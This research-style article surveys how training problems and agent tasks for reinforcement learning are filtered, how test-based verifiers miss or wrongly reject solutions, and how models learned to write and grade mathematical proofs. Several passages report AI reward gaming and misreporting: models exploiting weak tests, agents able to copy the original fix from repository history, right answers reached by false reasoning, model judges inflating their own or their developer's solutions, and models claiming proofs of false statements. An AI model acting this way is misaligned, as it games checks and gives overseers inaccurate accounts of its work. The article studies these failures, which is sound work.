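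There is some evidence that removing easy problems helps. Partway through training, a 7-billion-parameter model from Chen, Yang and colleagues scored 62.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Continuing with all 49,000 problems raised its score to 63.3%, while continuing with only the roughly 2,200 problems it had solved at most six times in 16 attempts raised it to 65.9%. The smaller set also led to a higher score than the full set on the 2025 examination, by 1.4 points.

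Li and colleagues still kept problems that their grading model solved four times in five. They found that relatively easy problems reinforced what a model already knew and kept training stable, especially without the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Both findings can be true, since a suite may need some easy problems for stability while the model learns mostly from hard ones. But the right difficulty depends on the training method as well as the model.

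### Five sets of rules compared

The pipelines agree more closely on mathematics than on code:

| Suite | Mathematics removed | Code removed | Difficulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1 | Proofs; problems with links or possible figures | Problems with missing or faulty tests | Remove if all attempts succeed or all fail |
| AceReason-Nemotron | Proofs; multiple choice; true or false; several parts; figures; long or complex answers; very short questions | Problems with several valid outputs; interactive problems; problems needing a website's own template | Mathematics: remove if R1 needs under 2,000 tokens. Code: remove if R1 fails all eight attempts |
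| MiroMind-M1 | Proofs; answers over 20 characters; questions not in English | Mathematics only | Remove if all five attempts succeed or all fail |
| SRPO | Proofs; several questions; problems needing images or tables | Problems needing special environments, file access or a network | Sort into three levels, then remove always-solved problems during training |
| DAPO | Anything without an integer answer | Mathematics only | Remove uniform groups during training |

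AceReason-Nemotron is unusual in filtering problems by response length, which measures effort instead of success. Its developers removed problems that R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens, assuming they needed little reasoning, and kept fewer of those that took between 2,000 and 4,000. The remaining problems tend to draw long responses from R1, so they give a model little practice in recognizing when a short answer is enough.

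Some suites reuse problems from earlier ones. Li and colleagues selected 62,000 problems from about a million candidates, which included Skywork's mathematics problems, all of DAPO's suite and about 50,000 problems from Big-Math, most of them rewritten. A problem that an earlier filter removed can therefore be missing from a later suite, even if that suite's developers would have accepted it. However, most of Li and colleagues' candidates came from NuminaMath, where the original problems are still available.

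### Programming problems

For code, most of the work is checking whether the tests are correct. He et al. kept a problem only if its original solution passed every test, and finished with 13,700 problems. Mistral ran all the available solutions and discarded tests on which they disagreed too much. When the solutions agreed but none passed a test, Mistral assumed that the test was wrong and replaced its expected output with the most common one. This keeps problems that a stricter rule would discard, but when solutions share an error, their wrong output can become the expected one.

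Chen, Yang and colleagues, whose own code suite had only 8,520 problems, studied how unreliable tests affect training. In one experiment, they added problems whose tests they couldn't confirm or whose official solution failed. The model's scores on new problems leveled off lower than with clean data. In another, they added problems with weak tests that accepted some incorrect programs, and accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspected that the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or use slow methods because the weak tests accepted such programs. These results give developers good reason to discard doubtful problems, even if that makes the suite much narrower.

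Many of the exclusions follow from the simplest kind of test, in which a program reads some input and the verifier compares the program's output with a stored one. If a task is to print any shortest route between two cities and there are two such routes, the verifier will reject whichever one isn't stored. Contest websites solve this by writing a special judge for the problem, but Chen, Yang and colleagues dropped such problems. The testing system that He and colleagues built can't handle more than one valid output either, as they acknowledge.

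*SRPO* excludes programs that read files, use a network or need a particular environment. These dependencies make tests slower and less repeatable, because a file may be missing or a server may respond differently the next time. But they are also ordinary in software work. The remaining problems are mostly self-contained puzzles, and a model can become very good at those without practising how to handle a configuration file or a failed connection.

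Even with these limits, checking code is slow. Chen, Yang and colleagues needed about 552 seconds to check 1,024 programs, compared with 3.9 seconds for 1,024 mathematics answers. They first separated mathematics and code training so that mathematics checks wouldn't have to wait for code checks.

### Questions about images

By 2026, developers were applying similar rules to questions about images. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with more than 250 datasets, kept 59, and drew 600,000 examples from them. They removed datasets with yes-or-no questions, to discourage guessing, and most datasets with low-resolution images. They then inspected about 50 examples from each remaining dataset, looking for an error rate below 5%, a single answer to each question, and a format that their reward could score.

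A language model next removed individual questions that were vague, unrelated to the image, not in English or impossible to answer from the image. It also removed questions that required a more exact number than anyone could read from the image. In three of the six categories, the researchers then dropped answers with several values, expressions they couldn't reduce to a number, and descriptions that would require a judgement about meaning.

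Sarch and colleagues found that their filters had mixed effects on performance. Filtering questions raised the average score on spatial tasks by 1.9 points but lowered it by 1.8 on science and mathematics and by 0.6 on locating and counting objects. Standardizing and filtering answers raised the score for knowledge and recognition by 2.1 points and made almost no difference in the other two categories tested. They kept both filters because the largest gains outweighed the losses and the filters removed ambiguous questions. Cleaner data therefore doesn't always produce a better model, at least when cleaning also removes useful variety.

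The researchers exempted image captions and open-ended instructions, which make up a sixth of the suite, from the answer rules. They found that the model had to train on these examples to keep its ability to chat about images. A developer can thus reserve a share for open-ended tasks in advance, instead of accepting whatever mixture the filters leave.

### Filtering while the model trains

Developers also filter during training, since a fixed set of problems becomes too easy as the model improves. Each step in the *SRPO* experiments used 256 problems, with a group of 32 rollouts for each. In nearly half of the groups, every rollout received the same reward, usually because the model solved the problem every time, so roughly 4,000 of the 8,192 rollouts produced no useful comparison. He and colleagues add that such groups can do harm when the training objective has other terms, such as a bonus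 for varied output, because those terms still act on these groups and gain weight relative to the reward.

DAPO and MiroMind-M1 discard uniform groups as they appear and draw more problems until they have enough for an update. SRPO waits until the model has gone through the whole suite, then removes the problems the model solved every time. It keeps those the model always failed, because the model may be able to solve them later. He and colleagues also remove fully solved problems between training stages, but they have already excluded the ones the starting model never solved.

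### Hard problems that models fail to learn

All these difficulty rules assume that a model can learn from a problem it sometimes solves. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, tested this assumption on three small models and found it often false. They called a mathematics problem hard if the model solved it less than 10% of the time before training. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model found the correct answer at least once during training but still had a success rate below 10% at the end, measured over 32 attempts.

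They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if it fell into that group in every run. As shares of all hard problems, the results were:

| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

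Excluding the last column, about half of the hard problems that the researchers could classify were unlearnable. Chen, He and Zhao tested whether this was because correct rollouts were too rare. They made every group contain exactly one correct and seven incorrect rollouts, reusing earlier successes where necessary, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained when they used groups of 64 rollouts, trained the model to imitate correct solutions, or relaxed the limits on how far each update could move the model.

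The reasoning behind the correct answers suggests a better explanation. The model can reach a correct answer by accident, and rewarding that accident teaches it nothing it can use again. One problem asked for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least 0. The model treated this solid region as a flat square, gave the square corners with negative coordinates, calculated its area as 256, and multiplied by 1/8 without justification to get 32, the correct answer. When GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning in correct rollouts, it gave lower scores on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

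Chen, He and Zhao also compared the problems' gradients, the directions in which training on each problem would change the model's weights. Easy problems had similar gradients, so progress on one helped with others. The gradients of unlearnable problems had little in common with the rest or with one another. The researchers had GPT-5 write similar practice problems and break the originals into smaller steps. The model learned the smaller steps well, but this barely helped it with the originals.

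The largest of these models had only 3 billion parameters, and the 10% threshold is a working definition, so the proportions may be quite different for a large model. But the finding shows a weakness in filtering by pass rate. Like the question about spherical surfaces, a problem that a model solves one time in 16 looks promising whether the model reasoned soundly or got lucky. Removing the lucky cases would require a verifier that also checks the reasoning.

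Further training before reinforcement learning may help more. Chen, He and Zhao compared a Llama model with two versions that other researchers had trained on another 20 billion tokens. Hard problems had more similar gradients in these versions than in the original, but the comparison didn't test whether the models could learn the problems.

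## How are agent tasks chosen, and what do their tests miss?

An agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers usually build programming tasks for agents from changes people have already made to real software, because such a change comes with a known solution and often with tests that can act as the verifier. These tests cover only part of what programmers want from a change, and they sometimes reject code that works.

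### Turning a past change into a task

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks made from reported software problems and their fixes. One task comes from a user's report that Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, ignored type hints. Type hints are labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. A programmer fixed the problem in a pull request that changed the tool's code and added tests.

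Converting a change like this takes four steps:

1. Restore the repository (the project's code and its history) to its state just before the change, and build an environment in which the software and its tests can run.
2. Split the pull request into the tests and the solution, often called the gold patch.
3. Run the tests with the new tests added, then run them again with the gold patch added too.
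4. Keep the change only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

The agent receives the user's report and the old code, but not the tests. Its solution counts as correct only if it passes both the tests that used to fail, which show whether it fixed the problem, and the tests that already passed, which show whether it broke anything else. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek built its own training tasks this way from millions of pairs of reports and pull requests. It kept an environment only if the reference patch made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests, and it trained its coding agent on 24,667 tasks.

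### From 29.5 million changes to 32,079 tasks

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reports how many pull requests remained after each step of an open pipeline covering 20 programming languages. In the table below, an issue is a bug report or request that a user posts on a project's page.

| Requirement | Pull requests left | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | – |
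| Adds or changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Is linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Comes from a sufficiently popular and active repository | 583,809 | 72% |
| Environment works and at least one test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% |
| Test results are the same in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The link to an issue matters because the issue supplies the agent's instructions. For some pull requests without a linked issue, the researchers had a model write instructions from the pull request's description and code, which produced more than 120,000 further tasks. These tasks are less reliable. A model judge checked 509 of them and found that 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution.

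The environment step removed 93% of the remaining candidates, mostly for practical reasons. An agent tried to install each repository's software and run its tests, and it succeeded for about a fifth of repositories. Badertdinov and colleagues gave it one attempt at each to limit the cost. In a separate trial on 103 repositories, the best version of the agent succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how another developer improved the installation process, raising the success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% and yielding over 100,000 environments. Many excluded changes may therefore have had good tests that the agent failed to run.

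Three language models checked each issue for clarity, and the pipeline kept it only if all three rated the problem as specified well enough. When the researchers tested one of these models against human ratings, 83% of the issues it flagged as unclear were also unclear to the human raters (precision), but it flagged only 10% of all the issues the raters found unclear (recall), so some vague issues probably remain even with three judges.

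Developers often filter again before training. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started from 21,336 tasks in an earlier version of this dataset and kept 7,249. It dropped tasks with changes to more than seven files or at least 500 lines, unclear issues, or tests that gave inconsistent results over 50 runs.

### Work that never becomes a task

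The first filter excludes the 71% of pull requests that include no tests. Many documentation edits must be in that group, since there is usually no program behaviour to test. Documentation can still appear in the suite as part of a larger change, but the tests won't score it.

The before-and-after rule also excludes some changes that have tests. When a programmer reorganizes code to make it easier to maintain, the program's behavior shouldn't change, so the same tests pass before and after, and none goes from failing to passing. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's account of a similar pipeline, cautions that the rule may not apply to new features. A test for a function that doesn't exist yet may not compile, which leaves no earlier result to compare.

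Design decisions are missing because every task comes from a request that the project's maintainers accepted and resolved, so someone had already decided the change was worth making. An agent trained on these tasks gets no practice in advising against a feature or asking a user which of two behaviours they want. The clarity filter removes the vague requests that would have let it practise asking. Filtering them out is a reasonable way to avoid unfair tests, but programmers normally have to work out what vague requests mean as part of their job.

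*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) tries to measure some of this work. It splits each task's clarified requirements and plan into separate points, and a model judge decides whether the agent covered each one. Its checks reduced more than 2,000 candidates to 163 tasks, so the benchmark still needed reliable tests even though it also scores planning.

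The tasks are also limited in size and infrastructure. Half the tasks in SWE-rebench V2 change 34 lines or fewer, although some change many more. Each task has to run in a single container (an isolated package of software), which limits coverage of systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue, as much commercial software does.

### What laboratories buy

Laboratories also pay companies to write tasks. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews for Epoch AI, a research organization, with 18 people who worked at companies that build training environments, at newer AI companies and at leading laboratories. Nine spoke on calls and the other nine answered in writing.

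They said that mathematics and programming came first and are still the most plentiful. The main growth is in coding and in enterprise workflows, which are office tasks such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making a pivot table. One founder expected these workflows to grow rapidly because laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This is close to Karpathy's later explanation of uneven ability, and the founder's company depends on knowing what laboratories will buy. (Interviewees who sell environments also have an interest in describing a growing market.)

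Office work can be quantified when its output can be compared with a reference. In one task, an agent builds a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a grader checks the figures against a reference table. This doesn't test whether a table was what the manager needed. DeepSeek goes further and has an agent generate tasks together with the functions that verify them. It made 1,827 environments for general tasks this way, so all of them were checkable from the start.

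Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several interviewees, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Mined tasks, which reuse existing tests, are much cheaper. Badertdinov and colleagues estimate that the model calls needed to install software in all 21,692 repositories would cost about $1,900, or six cents for each task they kept, though running the builds and tests cost extra. A laboratory can therefore get tens of thousands of mined tasks for less than the price of a few dozen written by specialists, which gives it a financial reason to train on work that happened to come with tests.

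Buyers also want tasks that are hard but possible. Several interviewees mentioned a minimum pass rate of about 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is 15% in a group of eight rollouts and 73% in a group of 64. One interviewee suggested retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A task the model never solves may be impossible, so one founder wanted a person to solve it first without seeing the answer.

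Interviewees most often described a good task as one that is hard to cheat on. For example, an agent may find the original fix in the repository's later history, so KAT-Coder's developers delete that history.

Unit tests can also miss differences in quality between solutions that pass without cheating. A researcher at one of the newer companies told Barber and Denain that many solutions probably pass the tests, but that some are "nicer solutions that have better trade-offs" in their engineering. If two rollouts pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, even if one is clean and the other will be hard to maintain.

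### Passing code that maintainers would reject

The leading laboratories do not publish their training suites, so the best public evidence on what the tests miss comes from benchmarks and experiments built like training tasks. The error rates below may therefore differ from those in the laboratories' suites.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one. The human author's 26 tests checked the function's results on emoji, Hindi and Chinese text, and other inputs. They didn't check whether the agent had documented the function or written tests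 for it.

The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, and judged that none was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project, without further work. Their reasons were similar whether or not the code had passed:

| Problem | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
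| Too few tests written by the agent | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

The tests separated working code from broken code fairly well, but passing them was weak evidence of the other qualities. Only four pull requests passed, which is too few to estimate rates precisely. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the average task took a person. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR had chosen issues with good tests, and such issues may be clearer than typical ones.

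METR's follow-up (2026) used more code and better-qualified reviewers. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which removed the most common complaint in the earlier study.

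Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the highest score to expect from a model and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and about eight minutes when maintainers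 did, though both estimates rely on a narrow range of task lengths.

Maintainers rejected some of the code for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. They rejected other code because they thought it broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests had also missed faults of the kind they were supposed to catch.

These results don't show that training on tests made the models write poor code, because METR didn't compare training methods. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Code quality accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer can evidently improve qualities that these tests don't score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most recent model METR tested, so it's unknown whether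 newer models have closed the gap.

### Tests that reject working code

The Pyreverse task has the opposite fault. The original programmer's solution included a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the user's report. An agent that makes the diagrams show type hints but calls its function something else will fail the tests.

OpenAI found this and other faults in February 2026, when it audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

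- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the implementation, as in the Pyreverse task.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the instructions didn't mention. One pull request fixed three problems with a mathematical function called `nthroot_mod`, but the task described only one, so models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

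OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were difficult for models, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the 500. That is still high for a benchmark that had already been carefully reviewed by people. In 2024, three experts checked each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI selected the 500. A pipeline that relies only on automatic checks may well let more faults through.

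METR's study seems to point the other way. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a solution they would merge. But METR hadn't selected those solutions at random, and the maintainers' standard was higher than OpenAI's. They could reject a working solution as too untidy to merge, even if it had failed the tests only because of a function's name.

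Models can sometimes pass unfair tests by remembering the original code. The tests for one task in the benchmark needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task's instructions didn't require. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had added it. In training, tests like these would reward that recall and reject reasonable solutions that lacked the parameter.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026, it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken,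 or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

The faults included both overly strict and overly lenient tests. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak test coverage as the main problem, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. Weak tests let incomplete solutions pass, which can make a model's score too high on some tasks, while tests that are too strict can make it too low on others.

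OpenAI traces the strict tests to how people write pull requests. A programmer writes tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and has no reason to allow for every other valid solution. Training tasks mined from pull requests have the same problem. Badertdinov and colleagues used a model to label tasks whose tests or instructions seemed unfair. In one comparison, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts but only 6% of the labelled ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a training suite, in which a model judge checks whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour.

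## What happened to proofs, which the filters removed?

Language models were bad at writing proofs in early 2025 and very good at it by 2026, even though developers had kept proofs out of most published training suites. Proofs are the clearest case of a task that the verifiability filter excludes. They come from the same contests and forums as the problems developers kept and use the same mathematics, but they have no short answer to compare. If leaving a task out of training does lasting harm to a skill, we should see that harm in proof writing.

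### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce bad reasoning on the problems that stay in the suite. Suppose a model must find how many regions appear in a circle when straight lines join every pair of five points on its edge. Two points give 2 regions, three give 4 and four give 8, so the model may infer that each new point doubles the number and answer 16. The answer is correct, so the verifier gives a reward of 1. But the doubling rule is false, because six points give at most 31 regions, not 32. The number of regions is one plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings, which is 1 + 10 + 5 for five points and at most 1 + 15 + 15 for six.

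If four of eight rollouts use the false doubling rule and the other four use the sound method of counting crossings but make arithmetic errors, GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. Someone grading the full solutions would do roughly the opposite.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this a basic limit of final-answer rewards. They add that models trained on these rewards judge proofs poorly and often accept ones with obvious logical flaws.

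### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) measured how far proof writing had fallen behind. They tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose six problems all require full proofs. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, so the solutions were unlikely to be in the training data, and later added newer models for a total of 11.

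Each model attempted each problem four times. Four judges, who had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one, marked the solutions out of 7 points. Two judges marked each problem independently, with partial credit for real progress. The researchers also tried three language models as judges and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows average totals out of 42 for five of the models:

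| Model | Human judges | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Yet leading models were matching top human competitors in contests with numerical answers, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That examination is a qualifying round for the olympiad, so some of the gap is due to the olympiad's harder problems rather than the need for a proof.

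Some of the mistakes look like habits from answer-based training. Many models put a box around a final answer when the problem didn't ask for one. On Problem 5, which asks for every k that makes a certain expression always an integer, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify, but then boxed only 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods such as GRPO for the boxing, which is plausible, though they didn't compare models trained in different ways. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, which is often enough to get a numerical answer right.

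The model judges' scores help explain why developers had left proofs out. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points while people gave them 0.9, so a developer who used it to supply the reward would mostly have reinforced wrong proofs. o4-mini gave scores closer to the human ones but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models.

### Gold medals in July 2025

Four months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, the olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions but didn't examine how the system worked. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions.

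The Decoder reports that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5% on the same olympiad, against 83% for DeepMind's special version. The problems were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the special version had both different training and more time to think, and DeepMind didn't separate their effects.

Luong and Lockhart say DeepMind used "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that could draw on more theorem-proving data, and gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints. In Ars Technica's *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, Luong said that training on final answers leaves models with "incomplete reasoning", and that DeepMind had used long written solutions instead. The hints and olympiad material may have mattered little, because another DeepMind researcher said a version without them also reached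 the gold-medal score. DeepMind hasn't said what scored the proofs during training.

OpenAI disclosed even less. In an interview for Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei answered a question about the training process with a general definition of reinforcement learning. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said that earlier reasoning models were good at tasks that are easy to verify. She credited much of the project's success to "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" and to letting the model think for hours, but she didn't describe the grader.

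### How DeepSeek trained a proof grader

In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training on proofs without reference solutions. It trained one model to grade proofs and then used that model's scores as the reward for writing them, with GRPO as the algorithm throughout. The method works as follows:

1. **Collect marked proofs.** Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had an existing model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
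2. **Train the grader.** The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score, provided it follows the required format.
3. **Train a check on the grader.** Mathematicians next rated the grader's written analyses, and the researchers used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the faults the grader lists really exist and whether they justify the score.
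4. **Retrain the grader.** Its reward is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented fault earns little.
5. **Train the proof writer.** This model writes a proof and then an assessment of its own work, and the grader scores both.

The third step deals with the same weakness that final-answer rewards have. A grader's score is itself a short answer, and the grader can get it right for the wrong reason. If a proof deserves 0 because it divides by something that may be zero, a grader that gives 0 but complains about a gap that isn't there would earn full reward in step 2. With the meta-verifier's help, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence.)

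For a response in the right format, the proof writer's reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is now the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. A worthless proof that the writer calls perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a complete proof that the writer rates correctly and explains well earns 1. The writer therefore does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it answers.

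As the writer improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the grader needs new marked examples. Shao and colleagues automated this marking by having the grader analyse each new proof many times. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked the analysis several times, and a majority vote decided whether the fault was real. A proof received a low score if enough of its harshest analyses passed this check, and a score of 1 if no reported fault was confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human marking.

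The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 international olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on DeepSeek's own grader. The model used a lot of computation. For each problem it began with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Choosing and refining the best proofs relied on the ability to grade, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from better proof writing and how much from better selection. The contest problems had also been public for months, unlike those that OpenAI and DeepMind attempted in July.

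### Checking every step with Lean

Developers can instead have models write proofs in a formal language. Lean, the best known, is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. For example, a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca holds because twice the difference between the two sides equals (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)², which can't be negative. In Lean, the model states the inequality formally and supplies the fact that these squares can't be negative, and the software confirms that the rest follows. The reward can then be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, as with a numerical answer.

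In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 used formal proofs to score 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. Shao and colleagues note that by 2025 another formal system, Seed-Prover, had solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad.

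Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. A bad translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the easy one. Formal proofs are also much harder to write when the mathematics is new. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 answered 74% of the platform's research questions that have a definite final answer but proved only 17% of 41 research-level statements in Lean. Some of those statements may need thousands of lines of code.

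### Results in 2026

By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 30% for the best model that Petrov and colleagues had tested on the 2025 problems. Models had also become better at grading proofs. On the 2026 contest, a jury of three models gave Claude Opus 4.6 46.4%, and human review raised this only to 47.0%. People reviewed the solutions after the jury had marked them, which may have made agreement more likely. Individual judges were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave the same solutions 66.1%.

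A model that can prove true statements may still fail to notice false ones. When the MathArena researchers altered results from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, while many other models did so less than 20% of the time.

OpenAI then moved from contests to open problems. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

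Only 42% of the main results had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer pointed out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

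Lean code can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the accompanying Lean code didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

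On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. A day later, two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, as described in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had run several independent checking programs on it.

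Alpöge released only the code because the machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long and unreadable. He acknowledged that he hadn't yet mastered parts of the argument. A formal check therefore doesn't show mathematicians why a result is true, which is something they want from a proof, as Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says in Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). A suite built on Lean would reward the 250,000-page proof and a clear ten-page one equally.

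### Transfer, new graders or more computing

The improvement has three likely explanations. Skills may have carried over from final-answer training, developers may have built graders for proofs, or models may have had more computing power. The evidence for each is incomplete.

If proof writing came mainly from transfer, models that do equally well on final-answer contests should do about equally well on proofs. MathArena's figures suggest otherwise:

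| Model | Final-answer contests | Proofs, 2026 USA olympiad |
|---|---|---|
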